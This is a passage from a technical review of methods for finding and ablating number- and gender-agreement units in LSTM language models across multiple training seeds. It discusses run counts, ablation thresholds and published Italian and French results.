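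Other studies also don't clearly show whether starting weights or data order matters more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two had about equal influence on how models treated inputs unlike their training data, and that neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may have somewhat more effect on which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. None of this work examines single units in LSTMs. Data order may influence whether a plural unit develops more than starting weights do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

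A test would need to combine each set of starting weights with each text order. Four of each give 16 runs, with the dropout seed held fixed. If networks with the same starting weights tend to have the same arrangement of number units under every text order, the starting weights matter. The same reasoning applies to text order. It is also possible that only the combination matters. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found this for small transformers that learned facts about the positions of cities and then had to learn a new task. They recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten trained networks. A network's original performance did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights.

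Training one network twice with all seeds the same is also worthwhile, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 24 such repeats for an image generator, with image-quality scores that varied about a tenth as much as those from runs with different seeds (standard deviation 0.047 against 0.438). For LSTMs, the repeat would show whether the number-agreement units have the same indices when nothing has been deliberately changed.

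### The same seed number in a different architecture

Suppose a researcher trains networks with 650 units per layer from seeds 1 to 5, then networks with 800 units per layer from the same five seeds. The two networks with seed 3 have almost nothing in common except the seed number, so they are not a matched pair.

A seed fixes a sequence of random-looking numbers, and the program fills the weight matrices from it one after another. If the word vectors come first, a vocabulary of 50,000 words with 650 values each uses the first 32.5 million numbers. With 800 values per word it uses 40 million, so every later matrix starts from a different place in the sequence. Adding a single word to the vocabulary also shifts these starting places. PyTorch also draws LSTM weights from a narrower range when the layer is larger, about ±0.035 for 800 units instead of ±0.039 for 650. If dropout and shuffling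 use the same sequence, they change as well.

The starting weights of the two designs cannot match, because 150 units in each larger layer have no counterpart in the smaller one. The two sets of networks are therefore independent groups, and a statistical test that pairs them by seed number would be wrong. A separate seed for the data can still give both designs the text in the same order.

### Checks before looking inside

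Some training runs go wrong, and a researcher should identify them before searching for number units. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Pythia, a family of openly released transformers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of fifty. Most runs of the same size had similar accuracy on standard language tests throughout training. Only two, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, were outliers, defined as runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden rises in prediction error during training.

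The weight statistics in those two runs departed from their usual course long before the test scores fell. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that the number of neurons involved in the agreement mechanism also jumped at the spikes. Anyone who had trained only one model of this size, using seed 3, could not have known that the result was unusual.

The first thing to check is the training curve, then the final perplexity. LSTMs that have trained properly should have very similar perplexities. In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, Arehalli and Linzen (2020) trained five networks of the same design as the English model of Lakretz and colleagues, varying the starting weights and the order of the text. Their perplexities all lay between 55.16 and 55.31, so a sixth run at 58 would be suspect.

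Similar perplexity is weak evidence that networks are alike in other ways. Yang and Park trained 278 transformers that differed only in starting weights and data order. The final losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the hard part of a new task ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that did well on it, about as many as expected by chance.

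Agreement accuracy therefore needs its own check, done separately for each condition. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* shows how an average can hide differences between conditions. Early in training, the Pythia models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", so they were right on singular subjects and wrong on plural ones, for an average of about 50%. A little later, the nearest noun had a strong influence, and accuracy fell in one of the incongruent conditions while it rose in others. Testing only simple sentences is not enough either, because the LSTMs that van Schijndel and colleagues trained on 10 million words or more were right over 99% of the time on average when the verb came straight after its subject, whatever the size of the network.

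The SP and PS conditions matter most because the later ablations depend on them. If an intact network scores only 55% on SP sentences, ablating a singular unit can lower the score only slightly before it reaches chance, so the researcher may miss the unit. Researchers should choose a minimum score before ablating anything and report how many runs fell below it. If they leave those runs out, they are measuring how often LSTMs that have learned agreement develop number units, rather than how often LSTMs in general do.

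### How much agreement varies between runs

Small differences in accuracy may reflect only the choice of sentences, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points when a condition has 600 sentences and accuracy is 90%. Differences between runs can be much larger. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, counting an item as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 100%, with a median of 96.9%. By the end of training, the median had fallen to 91.7%. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* also reports some variation between seeds during learning, with less stable patterns in the smaller models.

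Arehalli and Linzen's five LSTMs from 2020 are a closer comparison. They tested whether the networks made the same agreement errors as people in six published experiments, and found the critical human pattern in three of the experiments. For example, plural attractors caused more errors than singular ones. Their graphs show each network's average as a separate dot, which is good practice with so few runs. Their statistical analysis let each network have its own overall error rate but not its own strength of attraction, because the fuller versions of the analysis failed to converge. The significance tests therefore apply to the five networks together, and a strong average effect could hide one network with little or no effect.

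Two runs with the same accuracy often disagree about individual items. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each Pythia run with those of the original run of the same size. Agreement settled at around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five Pythia runs gave to the next word. The runs grew less alike for part of training, even as each got better at predicting text. Larger models then slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest never did. The runs differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the" and "of". The English LSTM has only 39 million parameters, near the small end of the Pythia range, so separate runs of it may well differ a good deal on verbs, though nobody has shown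 that the pattern carries over from transformers.

### How many runs

Suppose that a fraction p of all possible runs develops a certain mechanism. The chance that n independent runs all have it is pⁿ. If a researcher finds it in all n, values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.05 are implausible, and the smallest value that remains is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the mechanism appears in all five runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its frequency is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, so nearly half of all runs could still lack it.

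The table also gives the chance that a set of n runs contains no example of a variant, a different arrangement that only some networks have. If the variant's frequency is q, this chance is (1 − q)ⁿ. One column uses q = 7/19 (37%), from the Italian networks discussed below, and the other uses q = 10%.

| Runs | Lower bound if all show the mechanism | Chance of missing a variant found in 7 of 19 runs | Chance of missing a variant found in 1 of 10 runs |
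|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 10% | 59% |
| 8 | 69% | 2.5% | 43% |
| 10 | 74% | 1% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 59 | 95% | below 0.01% | 0.2% |

Three to five runs are common in this field. For example, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained three transformers for each of 96 artificial languages in *From Parallels to Divergence*. So few runs are reasonable for estimating average accuracy, particularly across so many languages, but they give little information about how often a mechanism occurs. Five runs would miss even the fairly common variant in the table about one time in ten.

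One exception does less damage than might be expected. If 19 of 20 runs have the mechanism, the lower bound is the value of p at which 19 or more successes have a 5% chance:

20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.05

If a result appears in 19 of 20 runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true frequency is about 78%, compared with 86% for 20 out of 20 and 69% for eight out of eight. Estimates near the middle of the range are much less precise. If 7 of 19 networks have a variant, the two-sided 95% interval for its true frequency runs from about 16% to 62%.

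Twenty runs seem a sensible target for an LSTM of this size. They are enough to show that a mechanism is typical and to reveal any common alternative, but they could easily miss a rare one. Only three of Yang and Park's 278 networks reached the top level on the new task, so a random sample of twenty would have about an 80% chance of including none of them.

The calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the researcher fixed their number in advance. The 16 runs of a four-by-four grid are not independent, because they share starting weights and text orders. The original English network should not count, because Lakretz and colleagues' discovery of two number units in it prompted the search, and including it would add a guaranteed success. The bounds also assume that every search is free of error. If the method sometimes misses a number unit, the count of networks that have one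 will be too low, and adding runs will not correct this.

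## Finding the units that carry number in each network

The search for number units has to work the same way in every run, because a researcher who searches one network more thoroughly than another will probably find more units in it. Researchers should therefore fix the test sentences, the ranking and the thresholds before the first ablation. The procedure below follows the one Lakretz and colleagues used for Italian in 2020, with some extra checks.

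1. Generate sentences of the "boys near the car" type in all four conditions (SS, SP, PS and PP) from the same words. Each noun then appears equally often as subject and with each verb form, so a preference for a particular word can't pass for knowledge of number. Every word must be in the network's vocabulary, because the placeholder for unknown words has no number.
2. Score the four conditions separately. Zeroing the English singular unit, 988, lowered SP accuracy by 33 points. If it had no effect on the other three conditions, the average over all four would fall by only about 8 points, and the unit would be easy to overlook.
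3. Set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn, as in the English study, to find out which ones the network depends on.
4. Rank the units by how much accuracy falls without them, with one ranking for SP and another for PS.
5. Ablate the top k units together, for k = 1 to 10. This guards against missing a mechanism that several units share. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples.

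Zeroing a unit here means setting its output, h, to zero at every word. Setting its memory to zero would have the same effect, because tanh(0) = 0 and the rest of the network receives only h. With 600 sentences per condition, step 3 requires running the network on about 3.1 million sentences.

### Why the incongruent conditions matter most

A network could lose its only long-range unit and still score close to 100% on SS and PP sentences, because the short-range units support the right verb in those sentences. They support the wrong verb in SP and PS sentences.

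An ablated network's accuracy falls to 50% in these conditions only if what remains favours neither verb form. If the network now follows the last noun, accuracy falls towards 0% in both SP and PS. If it defaults to the singular, accuracy falls towards 0% in PS but rises towards 100% in SP. Ablating enough units took PS accuracy below chance in all the Italian networks. A singular default can also hide a singular unit, because the network would choose the singular verb even without it.

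Testing only one sentence type may still miss some units. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina applied the same kind of search to French gender agreement, with up to 11 words between the noun and the word that agrees with it. They report that one kind of unit matters only over longer distances or across an attractor.

### Accuracy and success probability

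Accuracy records only which verb form has the higher probability. Success probability also records by how much:

success probability = p_correct / (p_correct + p_wrong)

Suppose a network gives "greet", the correct verb, a probability of 0.020 and "greets" 0.005, and an ablation changes these to 0.012 and 0.010. "Greet" still has the higher probability, so accuracy stays the same, but the success probability falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Conversely, if an ablation lowers the success probability of every sentence from 0.51 to 0.49, accuracy drops from 100% to 0% while the average success probability falls by only 0.02.

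Accuracy and average success probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten sentences each have a success probability of 0.60, and an ablation raises it to 0.95 for six of them and lowers it to 0.45 for the other four. Accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, but the average success probability rises to 0.75.

In the original Italian network, which Gulordava and colleagues trained, the two measures flagged equal numbers of units. The numbers may differ in other runs, so it is best to choose one measure for the ranking in advance and report both.

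### How large a drop has to be

A ranking of 1,300 units always has a top unit, even if none of them matters. If the effects of ablation were random draws from a normal distribution, the most harmful ablation would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations below the average.

Lakretz et al. and Sukumaran et al. both flag units whose ablation effect is more than three standard deviations below the average for all units (z < −3). In a normal distribution, 0.135% of values fall below this cutoff, so it would flag about 1.8 of 1,300 units by chance, or about 70 units over two conditions and twenty networks. Real ablation effects are unlikely to be normally distributed, since most are close to zero and a few are very large, so the number of false alarms could be higher or lower.

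A more serious problem is that z doesn't measure how far accuracy falls. In the original Italian network, zeroing unit 815 lowered accuracy from 98% to 95% in the SP condition and from 94% to 75% in PS, yet z was larger in size in SP (−30.1) than in PS (−27.1). The other units had so little effect in SP that the standard deviation was only about 0.1 percentage points. A unit could therefore pass the cutoff there with a drop of 0.3 points, or about two sentences out of 600.

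The z-score is also a poor way to compare networks, because it reflects how much a unit stands out within its own network. If ablating one unit lowers accuracy and ablating any of the other 1,299 has no effect, that unit's z is −√1299, or about −36, whether accuracy falls by 3 points or by 50. If two units have equal effects and the rest have none, each has a z of about −25. A minimum drop in percentage points is a better criterion. One reasonable choice is 10 points in at least one incongruent condition, the size of drop that Lakretz and colleagues reported for English.

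Ablating the unit should also cause a drop of this size on sentences that played no part in the search. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant unit changes the network's answer to 30 of 600 sentences, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. Among 1,300 such units, the one with the largest drop will show a net loss of about 18 correct answers, or 3 percentage points, by chance alone. On new sentences, ablating that unit will cause no drop on average.

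Ablating several units together may also lower performance simply because the network loses capacity, so the usual control is to ablate random sets of the same size. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows why this control is necessary. For each grammatical phenomenon, it selected 1% of a transformer's units using 500 sentence pairs and tested them on another 500. Replacing the selected units' activity with a mean value lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. In an LSTM, the random units should come from the same layers as the selected ones.

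Ablating a set of units may hurt agreement much more than ablating random units even if the set has little to do with agreement in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five transformers for the components behind six tasks. For whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, ablating a task's own components hurt it only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than ablating another task's components, depending on the search method. Individual neurons were much more specific to their task. A simple check for an LSTM is whether the ablated network still predicts ordinary text about as well as before and still gets "the boy greets" right.

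### Units that back each other up

Suppose two units each add 5 to log(p_correct/p_wrong), and an attractor subtracts 4. The total is 6 in the intact network, 1 if either unit is ablated, and −4 if both are. Accuracy therefore stays at 100% after each single ablation and falls to 0% when both units are ablated. In a ranking by accuracy, the two units would look the same as irrelevant ones, and the top ten might include neither. They would stand out in a ranking by success probability, which falls from 0.998 to 0.73 when either is ablated.

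Both measures would miss a unit that contributes nothing until another fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied such backups in GPT-2 small, a transformer. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Removing the three attention heads that mainly do this lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

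Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect in the intact model and again with the main set removed, then rank components by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC was about 0.40, so the ranking depends on removing the right heads.

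The same approach should work for an LSTM. The researcher keeps the top units at zero and ablates each of the others again, which takes no more ablations than the first search. Repeating the search after finding each new unit, up to ten units, would take about 13,000 ablations. Even that can miss a pair of units if ablating either one alone has no effect.

A unit's effect can grow after other units are removed even if it isn't a backup for them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested 81 components in four transformers that judged statements true or false. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in proportion to the signal from the model's main units. Of these, 52 opposed that signal, and their opposition shrank as the signal weakened. Removing the signal therefore reduces opposition that was already present in the intact model. Researchers should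 therefore also record whether each unit helps or hinders the correct verb in the intact network.

The top-k set can also contain units that contribute nothing. To find them, a researcher can restore each unit in turn while the others stay at zero. If accuracy doesn't recover at all, that unit probably doesn't belong in the set.

### Zero or the mean

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and its effect depends on how a unit codes number. Ahmad and colleagues put all replacement values on one scale. Take two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. Let a be the unit's activity in the sentence under test and a′ its activity in the other one. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a, replacing the activity with a value v gives

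λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A λ of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes its preference for singular or plural, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite number.

The table applies this to two invented units. The first is bipolar, with an activity of −0.8 for singular subjects and 0.8 for plural ones. The second is unipolar, with −0.8 for singular and 0 for plural. The mean is over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences.

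| Unit | Subject | Normal activity | λ with zero | λ with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | Singular | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bipolar | Plural | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unipolar | Singular | −0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Unipolar | Plural | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zeroing the bipolar unit removes its information about number. Zeroing the unipolar unit has no effect on plural sentences, but gives the unit its plural value in singular ones. This fits the results from the English network, where zeroing unit 776 or 988 damages agreement for only one number. Replacing the unipolar unit's activity with its mean should affect both kinds of sentence, but singular ones only half as strongly as zeroing does. The replacement value therefore partly determines whether a unit seems to matter for one number or both.

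The mean has to come from sentences balanced between singular and plural subjects. If 70% of the subjects were singular, the unipolar unit's mean would be −0.56, and λ would be 0.4 for singular sentences and −0.4 for plural ones. The unit would then favour the singular in every sentence. The mean should also be calculated separately for each word position, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), because an LSTM unit's output changes as its output gate opens before the verb.

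Studies of other kinds of network disagree about how much the choice between zero and the mean matters. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to the mean in networks that classify images. Li and Subramani repeated their own experiments with the mean and reached the same conclusions. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five of seven transformers, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The high correlations are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the study used one mean for all units in a model. In those five models that mean was almost zero, so the two methods were nearly identical.

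For LSTMs, it makes sense to search by setting each unit's activation to zero, which allows comparison with the published results, and then to ablate the top units again by setting each one to its mean activation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Damage on its own doesn't establish that a unit controls which verb form the network prefers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses two measures that address this more directly, both based on pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. Let G be the average of log(p_original/p_partner), where p_original is the probability of the verb form that is right for the original sentence and p_partner that of the form that is right for its partner. G is positive when the network reads the original sentences (G_original) and negative when it reads their partners (G_partner), provided that it handles agreement well.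 The measures are

necessity = (G_original − G_mean) / G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swap) / (G_original − G_partner)

G_mean is the value after the researcher replaces the activity of the chosen units with its mean. G_swap is the value when the network processes the original sentence but the chosen units have their activity from the partner sentence. In an LSTM, the researcher can make this swap at every word from the subject to the last word before the verb.

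Suppose G_original is 3 and G_partner is −3. If mean ablation lowers G to 0.6, necessity is 80%. If the swap changes G to −1.8, sufficiency is also 80%, and the network now prefers the other verb form on average. With these values, the preference reverses once sufficiency exceeds 50%. Necessity can exceed 100% in incongruent sentences, because a network without its number units may follow the attractor and push G below zero. Both measures become unstable if the intact network has hardly any preference. For example, if G_original is only 0.1, a drop of 0.1 gives 100% necessity.

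Necessity and sufficiency can differ for the same unit. A unit with a good backup has low necessity, because the network still works without it, but may have high sufficiency. Unipolar units should be tested jointly, because swapping only unit 776 in a plural sentence removes the plural signal but doesn't supply the singular signal, which comes from unit 988.

### Confirming what the units do

The first check is to plot the gates and memory of every unit in the top set, showing the mean for each condition and the standard deviation across sentences. A long-range number unit should show the storage pattern found in the English network, and a randomly chosen unit should not. A high damage ranking doesn't guarantee this pattern, since the third-ranked unit in the original Italian network showed no clear long-range storage of number.

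The second check concerns the output weights. In an LSTM, the network's preference between two verb forms just before the verb is an exact sum over the second-layer units:

log(p_correct/p_wrong) = Σ_j h_j (V_correct,j − V_wrong,j) + b_correct − b_wrong

Here h_j is the output of unit j, V holds the output weights and b is a constant for each word. A unit with large weights contributes nothing if its output is zero, so Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each weight by the unit's mean activity one step before the verb. The mean has to be calculated separately for singular and plural subjects, because a bipolar unit's positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out. The sum leaves out indirect effects, so a syntax unit that controls the gates of number units may contribute almost nothing to it.

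The third check is to decode number over time, as in the English study, to tell long-range units from short-range ones. The test sentences should contain nouns the classifier has not seen, because with only 20 nouns, a classifier that uses many units could learn to recognise the words themselves.

The last check uses a second set of sentences, with new words and at least one new template. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the sufficiency of the chosen transformer components stayed above 80% with new subjects or new verbs, but fell from 83% to 42% when an adverb came before the verb. The English template "the boys near the car kindly greet" would test for the same weakness in an LSTM.

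A network in which no unit passes these checks still counts as a run. Leaving it out, or lowering the threshold until a unit passes, would make number units seem more common than they are.

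## Results from twenty Italian and eight French LSTM networks

Two studies have applied this kind of search to several runs of one design. Lakretz and colleagues searched 20 Italian networks for units that carry number and gender, and Sukumaran and colleagues searched eight French networks for units that carry gender. The Italian networks seem to be the only published set in which anyone has reported on the units responsible for number in every run.

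| | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 20 | 8 |
| Differences between runs | Starting weights | Starting weights, and whether input and output share word vectors |
| Agreement tested | Subject and verb in number; noun and adjective in gender | Noun and adjective, and noun and participle, both in gender |
| Words in between | A phrase with a second noun | 0 to 11 words, with or without a second noun |
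| Ablations | Single units, then the top 1 to 10 together | Single units |
| Units that matter most | Two on average bring PS accuracy to chance | One to three listed per network |
| Gate patterns reported | Top number unit of every network | Units of one network |
| Default after ablation | Singular for number, none for gender | Masculine |
| Short-range units | Ten, in the one network examined | Not reported |
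| Syntax units | Not sought | One, in one network |

### The Italian networks and sentences

Gulordava and colleagues trained the original Italian network, which has the same design as the English one, on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. Lakretz and colleagues trained 19 more networks on the same text with the same hyperparameters, and report that they varied only the random initialisation. If that means the order of the text stayed the same, the results show the effect of different starting weights under a single text order.

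They chose Italian partly because its plural verb forms, unlike English ones, differ from the infinitive ("conoscono" is "they know", while "conoscere" is "to know"). The original Italian network also did better than the English one on sentences with one clause inside another, which were the study's main interest.

The number test uses sentences of the "boys near the car" type, such as "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("The boy next to the woman knows"). Unlike English "the", Italian articles show number ("il" is singular and "i" is plural), so the network receives a cue to the subject's number one word before the noun. "Alla" provides the same cue for the attractor.

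### Two or three ablations bring plural agreement to chance

In both the SP and the PS condition, each network had at least one unit whose ablation gave a z-score below −17.3, compared with the usual cutoff of −3. But no single ablation reduced any of the 20 networks to chance accuracy, whereas removing unit 776 alone had lowered the English network's PS accuracy to 48%.

Lakretz and colleagues therefore ablated the top-ranked units together. PS accuracy fell to chance in every network after fewer than four ablations, and the average over all 20 networks reached chance at k = 2. With more units removed, the average fell to about 10%, meaning the networks chose a singular verb for a plural subject about nine times out of ten.

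The paper reports that few units encode plural, under 0.2% on average according to the text and under 0.4% according to the graph's caption. Two units out of 1,300 are 0.15% and three are 0.23%, so the lower figure fits the average network and the higher one covers all of them.

The value of k at which accuracy reaches 50% depends on the rest of the network as well as the units that hold plural, so neither figure is a direct count of those units. Suppose three units add 4, 2 and 1 to log(p_plural/p_singular), and everything else subtracts 4. The intact network favours the plural verb by 3, and removing the unit that adds 4 reverses its preference. If everything else subtracted only 1, reversing the preference would take all three ablations. When the rest of the network favours the singular more strongly, accuracy therefore falls to 50% after fewer ablations, even if there are just as many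 plural units.

The English network may differ from the Italian ones because of its language or because of its particular run. If ablating a single unit never reduces accuracy to chance in 20 Italian runs, it probably does so in fewer than about 14% of Italian runs (the 95% bound), so the English result would be unusual for an Italian network. It is unknown whether the result is unusual for an English network, because the only published statement about number units in other English runs is the 2019 footnote, which gives no counts.

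### The default to singular

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that all 20 networks predict a singular verb by default when they lack information about the subject's number. The low PS accuracy alone is weak evidence for this, since matching the verb to the last noun could also cause it, but that would lower SP accuracy just as much.

SP accuracy was significantly higher than PS accuracy at every value of k, including k = 0 (p < 0.001), and Lakretz and colleagues report that the difference was consistent across all 20 networks. The short-range units may still contribute to the fall in PS accuracy, since they also favour the singular verb in those sentences.

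A network with such a default doesn't need a singular unit. Suppose the default adds 3 to the log-odds of the singular verb, and the attractor adds 1 to the log-odds of the verb form that matches it. The table compares two kinds of long-range unit, each with a strength of 6. The values are log(p_correct/p_wrong), so a negative value means the network gives the wrong verb a higher probability.

| Long-range unit | SP, intact | SP, unit at zero | PS, intact | PS, unit at zero |
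|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar, active for plural subjects | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Bipolar, active for both | 8 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

A network can be right in both conditions whether its unit holds one number or both, and in either case zeroing the unit ruins PS but leaves SP correct. Accuracy after ablation therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of unit. In the original Italian network, for example, the top unit, 815, holds both numbers, yet zeroing it lowered accuracy by 19 points in PS and only 3 in SP. Lakretz and colleagues describe the Italian mechanism as mainly dedicated to plural. The networks do depend on these units mainly for plural, but the units sometimes store singular as well.

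The intact English network showed the opposite pattern, with more errors in SP than in PS. Lakretz and colleagues suggested word frequency as the reason. This could also explain the Italian result, since the third-person singular is probably the more common of the two Italian verb forms in encyclopedia articles.

It is less clear whether the English network has a default. Lakretz and colleagues cite Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, who traced how much each input word contributed to that network's predictions and found that it defaults to singular. But a network with a singular default should depend little on a singular unit, and zeroing the English network's singular unit, 988, lowered its SP accuracy to 54.2%. Top-k ablations in several English runs, scored separately for SP and PS, would help to settle this.

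The Italian networks' errors also differ from the usual human pattern. Italian speakers, like English speakers, make more errors with plural attractors, but on these sentences the networks make more errors with singular attractors. Lakretz and colleagues leave the relation between the two kinds of bias to future work.

### Seven bipolar units and twelve unipolar ones

To check whether the units with the largest effects store number as the English units do, Lakretz and colleagues plotted the units' gates and memory values during the test sentences. They found the English storage pattern in 19 of the 20 networks, so the true frequency is at least 78% by the bound given earlier.

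The 19 networks differ in what the unit stores. Seven use a bipolar unit, whose input gate opens for both singular and plural subjects. The memory of unit 815, for example, is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. The other 12 use a unipolar unit. In the paper's examples, this unit responds only to plural subjects, and its input gate stays shut when the subject is singular.

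The English network has two unipolar number units, one for singular and one for plural. The published counts don't show how many Italian networks have the same pair. Lakretz and colleagues' public repository has gate and memory plots for all 20 networks in a folder labelled PS, which suggests that they chose the top units by the damage in that condition. Zeroing a unipolar singular unit does almost nothing to PS sentences, so such a unit could not top that ranking. Some of the 12 networks may therefore have a singular unit as well.

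The counts describe only each network's top unit, and other units in the same network may use the other coding. In the original Italian network, the units ranked after 815 by PS are 860, 1119 and 782. Unit 860 is unipolar and holds plural, but less reliably than 815 because the article before the attractor disturbs its output. The network counts as bipolar because of 815, even though it also has a unipolar unit.

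The paper gives no numerical rule for recognising the gate pattern or for distinguishing bipolar from unipolar coding. Most cases may be obvious from the plots, but a unit with a large value for plural and a small value of opposite sign for singular could be classed as either. One could compute the ratio of the smaller to the larger absolute memory value just before the verb, which would be near 1 for a balanced bipolar unit and near 0 for a unipolar one. A histogram of this ratio over 20 runs would show whether the units form two groups or a continuous range.

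The paper does not describe what the twentieth network does instead. Its PS accuracy also fell to chance after fewer than four ablations, so it depends heavily on a few units. Perhaps two units store the number jointly, or the top-ranked unit controls the gates of another unit that stores it. Based on ablation alone, this network would have counted as a full replication.

### Other units in the Italian networks

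The units' influence on the verb, measured as output weight times mean activity, decreases quickly with rank. Among the top ten units of the original Italian network, only the first four gave clearly different results for singular and plural verb forms. Averaged over all 20 networks, the product fell steadily with rank.

Four units affect the choice of verb in the original network. The third-ranked one may be a short-range unit, though, since it does not hold number across an attractor.

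Lakretz and colleagues looked for short-range units in the original Italian network only. They found ten, the same number as they had found in the English network with similar criteria. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the criteria involve thresholds. No one has reported how many short-range units the other 19 Italian networks have.

They did not look for syntax units in Italian, for lack of suitable resources. They argue that similar units must exist, because the networks handle long-range agreement and something has to control the gates of the number units. That is reasonable, but the control could be concentrated in one unit in some networks, like the English unit 1150, and spread over many units in others. The evidence for the relation between syntax units and number units still comes from a single English network.

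### Gender in the Italian networks

Italian adjectives agree with their noun in gender, so the same 20 networks could also be tested on sentences such as "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"). "Basso" is the masculine form and "bassa" the feminine. The incongruent conditions are MF, with a masculine subject and a feminine attractor, and FM, the reverse.

Average accuracy dropped sharply after one ablation and was close to chance after three, at 0.56 ± 0.04 in MF and 0.52 ± 0.02 in FM. In the original network, the top gender unit is 1100. Its memory is positive for feminine subjects and negative for masculine ones, and it keeps its value past the attractor. Its output weights separate masculine from feminine adjectives. The top number unit is a different one, 815, but both units are bipolar and in the second layer.

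Accuracy did not fall below chance in either condition, unlike PS accuracy in the number test, and Lakretz and colleagues saw no default to one gender. This holds for the average, but individual networks may differ. If the ± values are standard errors over the 20 networks, the standard deviation between networks is about 18 percentage points in MF and 9 in FM. Some networks could then default moderately to masculine and others to feminine without either default showing in the average.

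The gender results provide less evidence than the number results about whether the mechanism is consistent across networks. The paper shows the activity of the top gender unit only for the original network, so it is unknown how many of the other 19 networks store gender with the same gate pattern, or how many use bipolar coding for it.

The choice of nouns limits the conclusion too. All the nouns in the study's word list refer to people, such as "fratello" (brother) and "attrice" (actress), so grammatical gender always matches the person's sex. A unit that stored the subject's sex would pass the test as well as one that stored grammatical gender. The French study's examples avoid this problem by using nouns like "robe" (dress) and "sac" (bag), whose gender is unrelated to their meaning.

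### The French networks

Sukumaran and colleagues trained eight networks on French Wikipedia, each with two layers of 650 units. Five were untied, like the Italian networks, meaning that each word has separate lists of numbers for its input and its output weights. The other three were tied, meaning that each word uses the same list for both.

They tested adjectives, as in "la robe est bleue" ("the dress is blue"), and participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"). Some sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "la robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue" ("the dress that I like a lot is blue"). Others add an attractor, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), which may differ from the subject in gender, number or both.

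The study names each network by its seed. The table below lists the units it reports for each network, grouped by the kind of sentence on which ablating them hurt performance.

| Network | Singular nouns | Plural nouns | Both singular and plural nouns | Attractors or longer distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied 528 | – | 870 | 1098 | 958 |
| Untied 1571 | 914 | 1013 | – | – |
| Untied 704 | 863 | 1012 | – | – |
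| Untied 220 | – | – | 937 | – |
| Untied 73 | – | – | 1269 | – |
| Tied 528 | – | – | 1174 | – |
| Tied 704 (units 1262 and 930) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Tied 73 | 764 | 768 | – | – |

The question marks are there because the original table has only three entries for four columns in the row for tied network 704. Units 1262 and 930 clearly matter in that network, but it is unclear which sentences they matter for.

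The paper also gives inconsistent counts of important units. The abstract gives between one and five per network, the text gives two or three, and the table lists three networks with one unit, four with two and one with three. The threshold may explain the difference. For untied network 528, the graphs label ten units with a z-score below −3 in at least one condition, but the table lists only three. With so many sentence types, each unit has many chances to pass the cutoff, so the longer list probably includes some units of little importance.

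### Same layer, different numbers

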